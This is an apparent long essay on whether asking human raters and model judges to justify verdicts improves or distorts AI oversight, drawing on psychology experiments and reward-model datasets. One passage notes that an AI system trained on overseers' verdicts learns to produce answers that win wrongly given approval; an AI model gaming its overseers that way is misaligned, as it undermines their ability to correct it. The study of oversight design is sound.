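# Does giving reasons improve or distort the judgment of people and models that oversee AI?

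## What asking an overseer for reasons involves

People and language models oversee AI systems by judging what those systems produce, and in many oversight procedures they must also give reasons. A dataset that Nvidia released in 2024 is typical. A rater sees a prompt and two AI answers, scores each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then says which is better and by how much, on a scale from "slightly" to "much". The rater cannot choose a tie, but can mark a pair as so bad that picking a winner is pointless. The rater must also justify the choice in writing. For most pairs, three to five raters did this independently (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

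An overseer is a person or model whose verdicts on an AI system's outputs or actions are used to train, correct or approve that system. The verdict is the final score, choice or flag. Articulation means putting the reasons for a verdict into words, before or after giving it. Decades of experiments on people, and a few years of experiments on models, give reason to think that articulation can change a verdict and may not improve it.

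### Where verdicts go

Some procedures collect only preference labels, which are choices between two answers without the reasons for them. For example, the rater instructions in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for studying how models learn from human feedback, list some things to consider, such as whether the response is helpful, natural and accurate, and then leave the rater to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference".

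Developers mostly use such labels to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for how good an answer is. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training reduces the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Wang and colleagues got better results by multiplying this loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". With this weighting, if writing a justification made raters report stronger preferences, it would change the trained model even if they still chose the same answers.

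Overseers give verdicts mainly by pointwise scoring, where they rate each answer on its own, or by pairwise comparison, where they say which of two answers is better. Comparison picks up finer differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the Nvidia raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Raters who compare answers therefore often have to justify a preference too slight to show up in their scores.

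The overseer is increasingly a language model, called a model judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, describe judges working in both formats. For comparisons, they prompt the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, because the order can affect its verdict. Unlike a human rater, a model judge can also provide a judgment distribution, which is the probability it assigns to each possible score. Developers can use the most likely score as the verdict or average all the scores, weighted by probability. A direct judge gives its verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first.

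Some verdicts take effect at once instead of passing through a reward model. For example, a person or a monitoring model may have to decide whether an AI agent can run a command or send an email. If that verdict is wrong, there are no other raters to average out the error.

### What "explain your reasoning" can mean

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examines how raters read the answers they compare. In one example, a rater had to pick the more helpful of two answers about flavorings for beef patties. One suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other included the claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and the rater picked that answer. Estimates of where the rater was looking show attention concentrated on that phrase, but we can't tell from them why the rater preferred the answer.

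A request for reasons can set the rater one of several quite different tasks. We could ask the rater to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while reading, without adding anything for our benefit. We could ask how something works, such as why a marinade flavors meat or how the program in a coding answer arrives at its output. Trying to explain this tends to weaken the illusion of explanatory depth, people's habit of overestimating how well they understand something. We could also ask for a description of the answers, such as their tone. Describing things that are hard to put into words can impair later recognition or judgment of them, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

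We could also ask a rater to list reasons for preferring one answer. Psychologists call this reasons analysis when people do it before rating or choosing. The rater might write the list quite differently after learning that a supervisor will read it. The rater would then be under process accountability, which means expecting to have to justify how they reached a judgment, whatever its outcome.

People usually ask a model judge for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before its answer. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as generating intervening text that makes the correct answer more probable. This differs from a person reporting thoughts they are having anyway, because the written text becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its verdict. If the model gives its verdict first, the reasons cannot affect it unless the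 procedure lets the model revise. With a human rater, even reasons requested after the verdict may affect it, because a rater who knows the request is coming may start composing the justification while still reading.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

The best-established distinction in this area is between thinking aloud and explaining. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, drew it using a simple model of memory. Whatever a person is attending to is held in short-term memory, and they can voice it directly if it is already in words. If it is an image or an abstract idea, they have to find words for it, which takes time but adds no new information. When people are asked for reasons during a task, however, they often have none in mind, so they have to produce some, and doing so changes what they attend to. Ericsson and Simon put requests to report only certain things, such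 as every traffic hazard while driving, in the same class as requests for reasons. A rater who must flag every factual error while reading is in much the same position as the driver.

The experiments they reviewed mostly fit. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people solved letter-discrimination problems while thinking aloud and 20 solved them in silence. The two groups were equally successful, but the people who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith (1962) had people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions and later did much better on a harder version. Gagné and Smith thought this was because having to give reasons forced people to think.

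Two follow-up studies bear on the design of rating forms. Wilder and Harvey (1971) found that reasons stated silently cut the number of moves as much as reasons spoken aloud, with no difference in solution time, so the benefit seems to come from finding a reason rather than voicing it. Davis and colleagues (1968) gave the instruction only once, at the start. It had no effect on the training puzzle, though people needed fewer moves on the later test. Ericsson and Simon suspected that people under mental load stopped following the instruction. If so, an optional notes field, like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of people's preferences about what AI assistants remember, may neither improve nor distort the verdict much.

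Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the distinction in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who verbalized with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud slowed people down, but its average effect on performance was otherwise indistinguishable from zero (a correlation of −0.03). Being told to explain raised performance on average. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) lists 47 of the studies as thinking aloud, with up to 1,995 participants, and 27 as including explanation, with up to 875. The remaining studies probably fall under two other categories, directed and unspecified requests, which Altuntaç mentions in a master's thesis, *The Comparison of Concurrent and Retrospective Think Aloud Methods*.

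The size of the benefit from explaining is less clear. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that verbalizing with explanation accounted for 24% of the variation in performance. That would be a very large effect for a change of instructions, and I suspect someone mistook a correlation of 0.24 for 24%, when it would account for only about 6% of the variation.

Some studies depart from the average in each direction. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a study in which older adults who merely thought aloud gained about 11 IQ points on a test of abstract reasoning, though nobody has established why. Gilhooly and colleagues (2010) found that verbalizing lowered solution rates on spatial problems but not on verbal ones. In a simulated forest fire that required fast action, people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who kept quiet. The null result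 holds up on more ordinary tasks. In two studies with 201 people, reported in *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023), thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a test full of tempting wrong answers.

A rating form with a justification box makes raters explain their verdicts, so on this evidence we should expect it to change those verdicts. It is harder to tell whether the change is an improvement, because performance in these studies generally means getting a task right. That is a fair model of checking a proof or a program, but a poor one of deciding which of two condolence letters is better.

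### What would make a verdict better

Accuracy is the obvious measure of an overseer's judgment when the right answer is known. RewardBench, a standard test for reward models and model judges, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Wang, Zhang and Choi give a judge one point for picking the better response and half a point for a tie.

Much of what overseers judge has no known correct answer to check their verdicts against. One alternative is to measure their agreement with experts, but the experts may be wrong. It is easier to measure agreement among raters, often with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for the Nvidia raters rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, although no rater had become better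 at judging. Requiring reasons could also raise agreement without improving judgment, if everyone fell back on the same few criteria that are easy to write down.

Consistency means that an overseer gives the same verdict when judging the same case again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. A rater who explains a slight preference may therefore be justifying a choice they would not repeat three days later.

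Calibration is whether an overseer's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. A judge that is 99% sure of A and a judge that is 60% sure both pick A, so they have the same accuracy. But their squared error, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averages about 0.39 for the first judge and 0.24 for the second.

The last measure applies only to training. An AI system trained on an overseer's verdicts will come to produce whatever gets good verdicts, including answers the overseer wrongly approves. An overseer can do well on a fixed set of answers but badly on answers a model has learned to write to win its approval. I don't think it's obvious whether giving reasons helps here. It might stop an overseer from rewarding mere polish, but it might also lead the overseer to favor answers that are easy to defend in a sentence or two.

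These measures all concern the verdict, but reasons can also be useful as a record, for a developer who wants to know what raters care about or for a second overseer checking the first. Wang and colleagues collected justifications to make their data easier to interpret, and also tried training models on them. A model trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model of the same type trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. We can't tell from this whether justifying their choices made the raters choose better or worse, because the dataset has no comparison group of raters who didn't have to give justifications.

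A justification may also be low in faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the verdict. It can leave out reasons simply because space is limited. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset, limited justifications to one or two sentences. They averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier dataset, and mentioned fewer qualities of the answers. About half contained a word related to correctness, but correctness may also have influenced the other choices.

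### Checking or displacement

People who favor asking overseers for reasons expect the request to make them check their judgment. A rater who has to say why an answer is better must look again for something that makes it better, and sometimes there is nothing. Research on learning gives this view some support. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a meta-analysis of 64 studies by Kiran Bisra and colleagues in which prompting students to explain material to themselves improved learning by about half a standard deviation. Part of the benefit, on this account, is that students notice what they don't know. The support is indirect for oversight, because students explaining a text are not judging it.

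The opposing expectation is that asking for reasons displaces what the judge knows but cannot say. Much skilled judgment is tacit, meaning that it draws on cues the judge cannot fully state. Ericsson and Simon's model allows for this, since a well-practiced process runs without leaving its intermediate steps in short-term memory, where a person could report them. In experiments with artificial grammars, people learn to tell well-formed strings of letters from malformed ones but cannot say how they do it. A judge who relies on tacit knowledge will still give reasons when asked, drawing on whatever they can put into words. The worry, which Hertzum and Holmegaard trace to Wilson and Schooler (1991), is that the judge will then look for the option with the best reasons instead of the best option.

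Giving reasons could easily improve some judgments and distort others. One sentence can cover everything that matters in solving the Tower of Hanoi, but very little of what matters in recognizing a face. This is a problem for oversight because a single rater gets both kinds of work, often under one set of instructions. Under the *AlpacaFarm* guidelines, for example, raters judge whether a response is factually accurate and also which of two poems they prefer.

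## Explaining how something works exposes gaps in understanding

The hope that giving reasons will make overseers check their own judgment rests largely on one kind of experiment. People say how well they understand something, try to explain how it works, and find that they understood less than they thought. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the first of these experiments in 2002 and named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

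### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training used crossbows to illustrate what a person with a 1, a 4 or a 7 could explain. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the next step, in which they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items worked. They then rated their understanding again.

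Rozenblit and Keil then asked participants a question they could answer only if they understood the mechanism, and later showed them an expert's explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped strongly each time they rated themselves again, and that their ignorance often shocked them. The first drop matters most for oversight, because nobody had yet told participants anything new and they had only tried to write down what they thought they knew.

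The effect is easy to reproduce. In *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found it again for devices in three preregistered studies (they published their plans in advance) with 607 people in total.

People judge some other kinds of knowledge more accurately. Their ratings fall little or not at all for facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of movies. A rater checking an AI's answer therefore probably has a fair idea of whether they know a date, but is more likely to be mistaken about whether they understand why a program works.

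Ylikoski lists several causes that Keil has suggested, and some of them apply almost directly to reviewing. People can work out a lot about an object while looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. They also know what a part does, such as that brakes stop a car, and feel that they understand how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* makes a related point about language. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, so a person who can pair it may well say that they know how it works.

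Regression to the mean could also explain the falling ratings. Some people will rate themselves too high by chance, and their next rating will tend to be closer to average whatever they do in between. The results for facts and procedures count against this, since chance errors should shrink there too, but the comparison is only fair if people's first ratings were similarly high there.

Wilson's own experiments raise a different doubt, because ratings fell even for devices that participants hadn't tried to explain. Participants explained six devices, then re-rated those six along with six others, and ratings fell more for the others. People seem to draw a general lesson, probably a fair one, about how little they know, so a lower rating doesn't show that someone has found a specific flaw in their understanding of that item. The lesson also wears off to some degree, since ratings fell again,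 and by more, when Wilson repeated the procedure a week later.

Writing an explanation down seems to help. Wilson cites work by Johnson and colleagues (2016) in which people who only thought about how they would explain something lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but by less than people who wrote the explanation out. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, however, silent reasons worked as well as spoken ones. This may be because people can see whether a puzzle move works, but can miss that an explanation is vague until they write it down.

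### Knowing less without changing one's mind

A fall in rated understanding matters to oversight only if it changes the overseer's verdict. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested whether such a fall changes people's positions on policies. They asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policies, including a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then had each person explain how two of them work. Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

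Their positions also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as distance from the middle of the scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest). Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People who have just explained something badly may feel obliged to sound less sure, so the other 111 participants gave their position only afterward. Their average extremity was 1.19.

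The second experiment is closer to the choice someone faces when designing a rating form. Fernbach and colleagues asked 47 people to explain how the policies work and 65 to list their reasons for supporting or opposing them, a form of reasons analysis. Only the people who explained the policies became more moderate. Listing reasons slightly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, mostly because of those who couldn't give any reason. People whose reason was simply an evaluation of the policy became more extreme in their positions.

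Fernbach and colleagues think this is because people can base reasons on values, hearsay or general principles, none of which takes much knowledge. The typical justification box prompts raters for reasons of this kind. A rater can write that answer A is clearer and more helpful without knowing whether its method works.

In a third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who explained how the policy would work.

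The effect on attitudes has not replicated. FORRT, an open-science organization that records replications, lists two papers that tried to reproduce these results in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, and both failed. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the donation experiment once, with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues (2023) reached the conclusion in their title, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. The original evidence was also weak. Extremity changed by 0.13 on a three-point range, and the difference between explaining and listing reasons was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

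The effect on rated understanding did hold up. Crawford and Ruscio's participants also said they understood a policy less well after trying to explain it, but they kept their positions rather than moderating them. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm the older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it.

It's unclear how far this applies to overseers. A person can reasonably support a carbon policy because they care about the climate, without knowing how permit trading works, so discovering this gap needn't change their view. It's harder to justify approving a computer program without knowing how it works. But much of what raters judge, such as tone or tact, is closer to the policy case.

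People also overrate their arguments. In *The Illusion of Argument Justification* (2014), Fisher and Keil asked people to rate how well they could justify their positions on 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and the existence of God, and then to write their best argument on four of the topics. Among the 95 people analyzed, the average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72 out of 7 after writing. Fernbach and colleagues found only a small fall after people listed reasons, and Fisher and Keil suggest that the results differ because the topics did. In their view, people imagine that they understand the mechanism of a technical policy, whereas on a familiar dispute with no real mechanism they imagine that they have a good argument.

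Fisher and Keil also compared people's ratings with an outside standard, which most studies of this kind don't do. Independent judges from the same pool of participants scored 36 of the arguments. After writing their arguments, the writers rated them 4.03 on average, which was lower than before but still above the judges' average of 3.31. People who cared more about a topic also rated their arguments higher, but the judges didn't find those arguments significantly better.

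Asking for a list of pros and cons instead of an argument didn't change this. Having people argue the other side first helped somewhat. People who cared a lot then no longer started out with a higher opinion of their own case, though everyone still rated themselves lower after writing it. The equivalent for a rater would be to make the best case for the answer they are about to reject.

### What it takes for a noticed gap to help

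None of these experiments could show that a verdict improved, because there was no correct position on the flat tax to compare it with. Research on learning comes closer because it measures what people can do afterward. In the late 1980s, Michelene Chi and colleagues described the self-explanation effect, having found that the students who learned more from worked physics examples were those who explained the steps to themselves. Explaining might have helped them, or good students might simply explain more. The meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, suggests that explaining itself helps, because the experimenters prompted students to explain. The gain of about half a standard deviation would put the average student who explained ahead of roughly 70% of those who didn't.

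The kind of prompt seems to matter. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks the results down:

| What the prompt asked students to do | Average gain (standard deviations) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualize | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Reflect on their own thinking (metacognitive) | 0.19 | 3 |

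Justifying, which is what most rating forms ask for, helped about half as much as conceptualizing. Prompts aimed at students' awareness of their own thinking produced the smallest gain, but with only three studies it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These comparisons are between studies with different students and materials, so the type of prompt may not explain the differences.

Even the larger gains don't transfer directly to oversight. A student who notices a gap can usually fill it from an open textbook and is then tested on the same material. An overseer has to give a verdict within minutes, often with nothing at hand that would fill the gap. In mathematics, the benefit of explaining is clearest on tests taken right away, and there is much less evidence that it lasts or that it appears in ordinary classrooms.

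Noticing a gap in their understanding can improve an overseer's verdict only if they act on it, such as by running a test or asking someone who knows. Wilson points to research suggesting that people who overrate their understanding may turn down expert advice, so recognizing their gaps might make them more willing to take it. This could backfire in oversight, because the most convenient expert is often the AI system under review, and a reviewer who has just discovered how little they understand may trust it instead of checking its work.

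AI may also help create the illusion of understanding. In experiments by Sloman and Rabb (2016), people rated their own understanding of a made-up phenomenon more highly after learning that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, extends the idea to people who can ask an AI for an answer at any time, and adds that they may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust the source's authority. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but reviewers of AI output are in this position because the work they review often comes with an explanation.

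### A patch for a double charge

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. An AI system writes a patch that looks up an order before charging the card and stops if the order's status is "paid". The system also writes a one-line summary, "Prevents duplicate charges by checking payment status", and a test that pays for an order, tries to pay again, and confirms that the second attempt fails. The test passes, and a reviewer has to decide whether to approve the patch.

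If the form asks why the patch is good, the reviewer can truthfully write that it checks whether the customer has already paid, but that answer rewords the AI's summary. Wilson describes an experiment by Meyers and colleagues (2023) in which people who only copied out an explanation lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but by less than people who had to come up with one.

If reviewers have to explain on the form, step by step, how the patch prevents a double charge, they must begin with how a double charge happens. Suppose a customer clicks "Pay" twice, 0.2 seconds apart. On the first click, the program checks that the order is unpaid and contacts the card company. The card company takes 0.8 seconds to reply, and only then does the program change the status to "paid". The status is still "unpaid" when the second click arrives, so the program charges the card again. The patch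 works only if the second click comes after the first payment has gone through, which is the only case the AI's test covers.

Here the explanation turned an approval into a rejection because the reviewer knew that the program can handle two requests at once and that payments take time. A reviewer who didn't know this might get stuck at the second click and realize that they don't know what information the program has at that point. The experiments on the illusion suggest that this reviewer would then rate their understanding lower, but not that they would reject the patch. If the test passes and the form offers only "approve" and "reject", many would probably approve it anyway. It would help if the form let them name the step they couldn't explain, so that someone else could check it.

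Another reviewer might not get stuck, and might write confidently that the program treats the order as paid. This explanation is wrong, but it has no gap for the reviewer to notice.

A prediction would catch that mistake. Ylikoski points out that people can show they understand something by explaining it, predicting what it will do, or controlling it. The form could ask what will happen if two requests arrive 0.2 seconds apart, and someone could then run the test. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, a similar tool used by scientists, for exposing such illusions. Asking for predictions also lets people report judgments they can't explain. An experienced programmer may feel sure that the patch will fail under heavy traffic without being able to say why, and couldn't record that judgment on a form that accepts only explanations.

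### Models that explain a concept but misapply it

People discover the limits of their understanding when they try to explain something and can't. But a language model may explain a concept correctly and still be unable to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When asked about the result, it recognized that the words didn't rhyme.

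Mancoridis and colleagues define "potemkin understanding" as a pattern of errors that would seem very strange in a person. Human misunderstandings tend to be few and regular. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that any human whose f matches f* on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on the whole keystone set but differs elsewhere.

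Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use the concepts they could define, drawing 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong 40% of the time when producing an example, 40% when editing one, and a little over a quarter of the time when deciding whether an example fitted the concept. This last task is the most like a judge's, and guessing would have been wrong half the time.

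In a separate test, models produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later had to identify which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did so in only about 2%, yet it got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, as many as any model in the study.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the error rates are probably lower now. Mancoridis and colleagues also assumed that people who can define a concept can apply it. They supported this with examples of mistakes that no such person would make, rather than with scores from people who took the same tests. On some of the tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, a person who knows the definition could easily make mistakes too.

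Still, a correct explanation was weak evidence that these models could apply the concept, and a developer choosing a model judge would learn more from testing it on cases. A model reviewing the shop's patch might correctly define a race condition, an error that depends on which of two processes acts first, and then approve the patch even though it contains one. The developer could test whether the model can apply the definition by asking it what will happen when two requests are sent 0.2 seconds apart, then sending them and comparing the result with its prediction.

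## Describing what was seen can impair recognition

Putting a judgment into words can reveal the limits of a reviewer's knowledge, as when they get stuck explaining a patch, but it can also interfere with knowledge that was sound. In an effect called verbal overshadowing, people who describe a face they have seen are sometimes worse at recognizing it later than people who never described it.

### The robbery video

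In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery, then gave them 20 minutes of unrelated work. Half then described the robber in writing, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of eight men, including the robber, and could pick one or say that the robber wasn't there. Of the people who had listed capitals, 64% picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

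Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. To settle the matter, 31 laboratories repeated the experiment with the original video and photographs, and Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) published the results in *Registered Replication Report*. Their protocol mistakenly had people describe the robber straight after the video, before the 20 minutes of unrelated work instead of after it. One laboratory noticed the mistake, and before anyone had analyzed the data, the organizers decided on a second round in the original order, which 22 laboratories ran.

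People who described the robber straight away picked him 4 percentage points less often than people who listed countries and capitals (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). When people described him after 20 minutes, the gap was 16 points (12 to 20), and all 22 laboratories found a difference in that direction. The 4-point effect was too small for any one laboratory to detect, so simply counting significant results would have suggested a failure to replicate.

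### Why timing matters

Changing the order of the tasks changes both how long people wait before describing the face and how long they wait between the description and the lineup. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, explains why it matters which interval is responsible. Police rarely show witnesses a lineup moments after taking a description, so an effect that depended on a short gap there would seldom arise in practice. But police also rarely interview witnesses right after a crime, so most eyewitnesses are at risk if the delay before the description causes the impairment.

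In *Nonlinear effect amplification*, Protzko, Lundmark and colleagues varied the timing more finely, in an online study of 4,501 American adults. Everyone saw the lineup 25 minutes after the video, but they described the robber after 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes. Describing him made almost no difference at 5 or 10 minutes, and lowered accuracy by 6 or 7 points at 15 and 20. This doesn't fully separate the effect of the delay before the description from that of the delay after it, because people who described the face later also saw the lineup sooner afterward. The results do suggest that a description can impair recognition without coming immediately before the lineup, since the 15-minute group did five more minutes of puzzles in between and still showed the full deficit.

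In *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013) found that describing a face impaired recognition in both children and adults. Unlike some other studies, theirs found no link between delay and accuracy.

Protzko and colleagues also found that people who described the robber for one minute lost about as much accuracy as people who wrote for five minutes. A short comment box may therefore be no safer than a long one.

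### Worse recognition or more caution

The lineups in the 1990 experiment and the 2014 replications always included the robber, so "not present" was always a wrong answer. Struggling to describe the robber's face may have made people less confident and more reluctant to pick anyone, without harming their memory. To rule this out, researchers also need lineups without the robber, where that reluctance would make people more accurate.

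Several teams have used such lineups, including Clare and Lewandowsky in a 2004 experiment that Mickes and Wixted discuss in *On the applied implications of the “Verbal Overshadowing Effect”*. Describing the culprit cut correct identifications from 80% to 63%, but it also cut false identifications of an innocent suspect from an estimated 13% to 8%. The ratio of correct to false identifications therefore rose from about 6 to about 8, so identifications by people who had written a description were more trustworthy, though there were fewer of them.

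*The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, by Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, used the robbery video again and tested both timings, with the robber sometimes absent from the lineup. In other versions, people saw a single photograph and had to say whether it showed the robber.

| Test | When people described the robber | Correct identifications, without and with a description | False identifications, without and with a description | Were people worse at telling the robber from others? |
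|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup | Straight after the video | 49%, 52% | 11%, 9% | No |
| Lineup | After 20 minutes | 62%, 38% | 9%, 7% | Yes |
| Single photograph | Straight after the video | 65%, 57% | 29%, 18% | No |
| Single photograph | After 20 minutes | 68%, 43% | 25%, 17% | Yes |

The last column uses people's confidence as well as their choices. It gives the chance that someone shown the robber's photograph is more confident that the man pictured is the robber than someone shown an innocent man's photograph. That chance is 50% if neither remembers anything and 100% if memory is perfect. In the last version of the experiment, it was 77% without a description and 70% with one. Describing the robber after a delay therefore made people both more cautious and worse at recognizing him, while describing him at once seems to have made them only more cautious.

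So caution can't explain everything. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had also found a deficit in an experiment that offered no "not present" option, but Clare and Lewandowsky found no deficit when they forced people to choose. The question is still open, and Kleider-Offutt and Meacham (2026), in *When words paint the picture*, give both reluctance to choose and impaired memory as possible causes.

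### How a description could interfere

If memory does suffer, this may be because people come to rely on their description instead of what they saw. Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, describe an experiment by Meissner and colleagues in which the impairment was strongest when people had to fill 25 lines with their description, guessing if necessary. These people probably invented details and later looked for a face that matched them.

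This could also explain the role of delay. Wilson and colleagues gave the descriptions to new participants who had never seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs. Of those given descriptions written straight after the video, 14% succeeded, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 3% of those given descriptions written 20 minutes later. The later descriptions used fewer words that distinguished the robber from the other men, so anyone relying on them would have been looking for a rather generic face.

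Other results don't fit this explanation. In many studies, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognizing the face. Describing one face has also made people worse at recognizing a different one, and in an experiment by Westerman and Larsen, describing a car impaired memory for a face. The original memory also seems to survive being described. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite an experiment in which the impairment shrank when people had to respond quickly, as we would expect if the visual memory comes to mind before the verbal one.

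Schooler (2002), in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift*, argues that people who describe a face go on looking at faces the way they did while describing it. We recognize faces largely as wholes but describe them feature by feature, so someone who has just written about a nose and a chin may also examine the lineup feature by feature. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar deficit without having people describe anything. They showed people large letters made of small ones. People who reported the small letters were then worse than a control group at identifying the robber, and people who reported the large letters were better. In another experiment, listening to music or working on a maze after the description removed the deficit.

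Chin and Schooler note that researchers have rarely measured this change in processing directly. They expect different mechanisms to operate in different situations, which seems the most reasonable reading of the mixed results.

### When perception outruns vocabulary

Descriptions do the most harm when people can perceive more than they can say. Melcher and Schooler (1996) had people taste a wine, describe it or do something else, and then try to pick it out from other wines. Describing the wine impaired recognition only among untrained regular wine drinkers. People who didn't drink wine had noticed little that a description could leave out, and trained experts had words for what they tasted.

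The three groups may have differed in other ways, so Melcher and Schooler later gave people different kinds of training on mushrooms. People who had practiced telling mushrooms apart by sight were worse at recognizing a mushroom after describing it. Describing a mushroom tended to help people who had learned concepts for classifying them. So asking people to describe what they saw can improve or impair their judgment, depending on whether they have the vocabulary to describe it.

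The effect also depends on the type of task. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that talking through their thoughts impaired people's performance on insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly, but not on problems they could solve step by step. Describing something is usually safer when it is easy to put into words, but easily named pictures can be harder to rotate in the mind, apparently because people remember the name at the expense of the shape.

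In several studies, the effect weakened, disappeared or reversed as people went through more trials. This matters for oversight because a rater may judge hundreds of answers, whereas most people in the face experiments saw one lineup.

### Rules people follow but cannot state

Faces and wines are hard to describe because we have few words for them. Arthur Reber's experiments on artificial grammars, which began in the 1960s, show that people can also recognize patterns in strings of letters without being able to describe them, even though anyone can read the letters aloud. Reber wrote a set of rules for producing strings of letters. Such rules might allow TXS, TXXS and TXXXS but not TSX. People memorized some of the strings without knowing there were any rules. Reber then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They did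 clearly better than chance but could not state the rules.

Fallshore and Schooler (1993) tested whether putting this kind of knowledge into words interferes with it. They reported that people who described what they had learned were worse at applying it to new strings. Liu and colleagues have since given language models versions of both this task and the face task.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this knowledge can be put into words. Dulany and colleagues (1984) asked people to mark the letters that made a string right or wrong, and found that the marks could account for how well people sorted the strings. People may therefore be able to point to what guides them even when they can't state a general rule.

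### Which oversight judgments are similar

Applying these results to oversight is an inference, since the people in these experiments were identifying robbers, wines and letter strings, not judging AI systems. The closest parallels are judgments that depend on many small cues at once and that the overseer has few words to describe. A rater may feel that a story reads like an imitation of its author, or that a face in a generated image looks wrong. Someone watching an AI agent may feel that its behavior is odd before they can point to an action that breaks a rule. As with Reber's strings, the overseer can quote every word or list every action but still not be able to state the pattern.

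By contrast, checking a date or a step in a proof is more like solving an analytic problem. The relevant facts are easy to put into words, so there is less nonverbal information for a description to displace.

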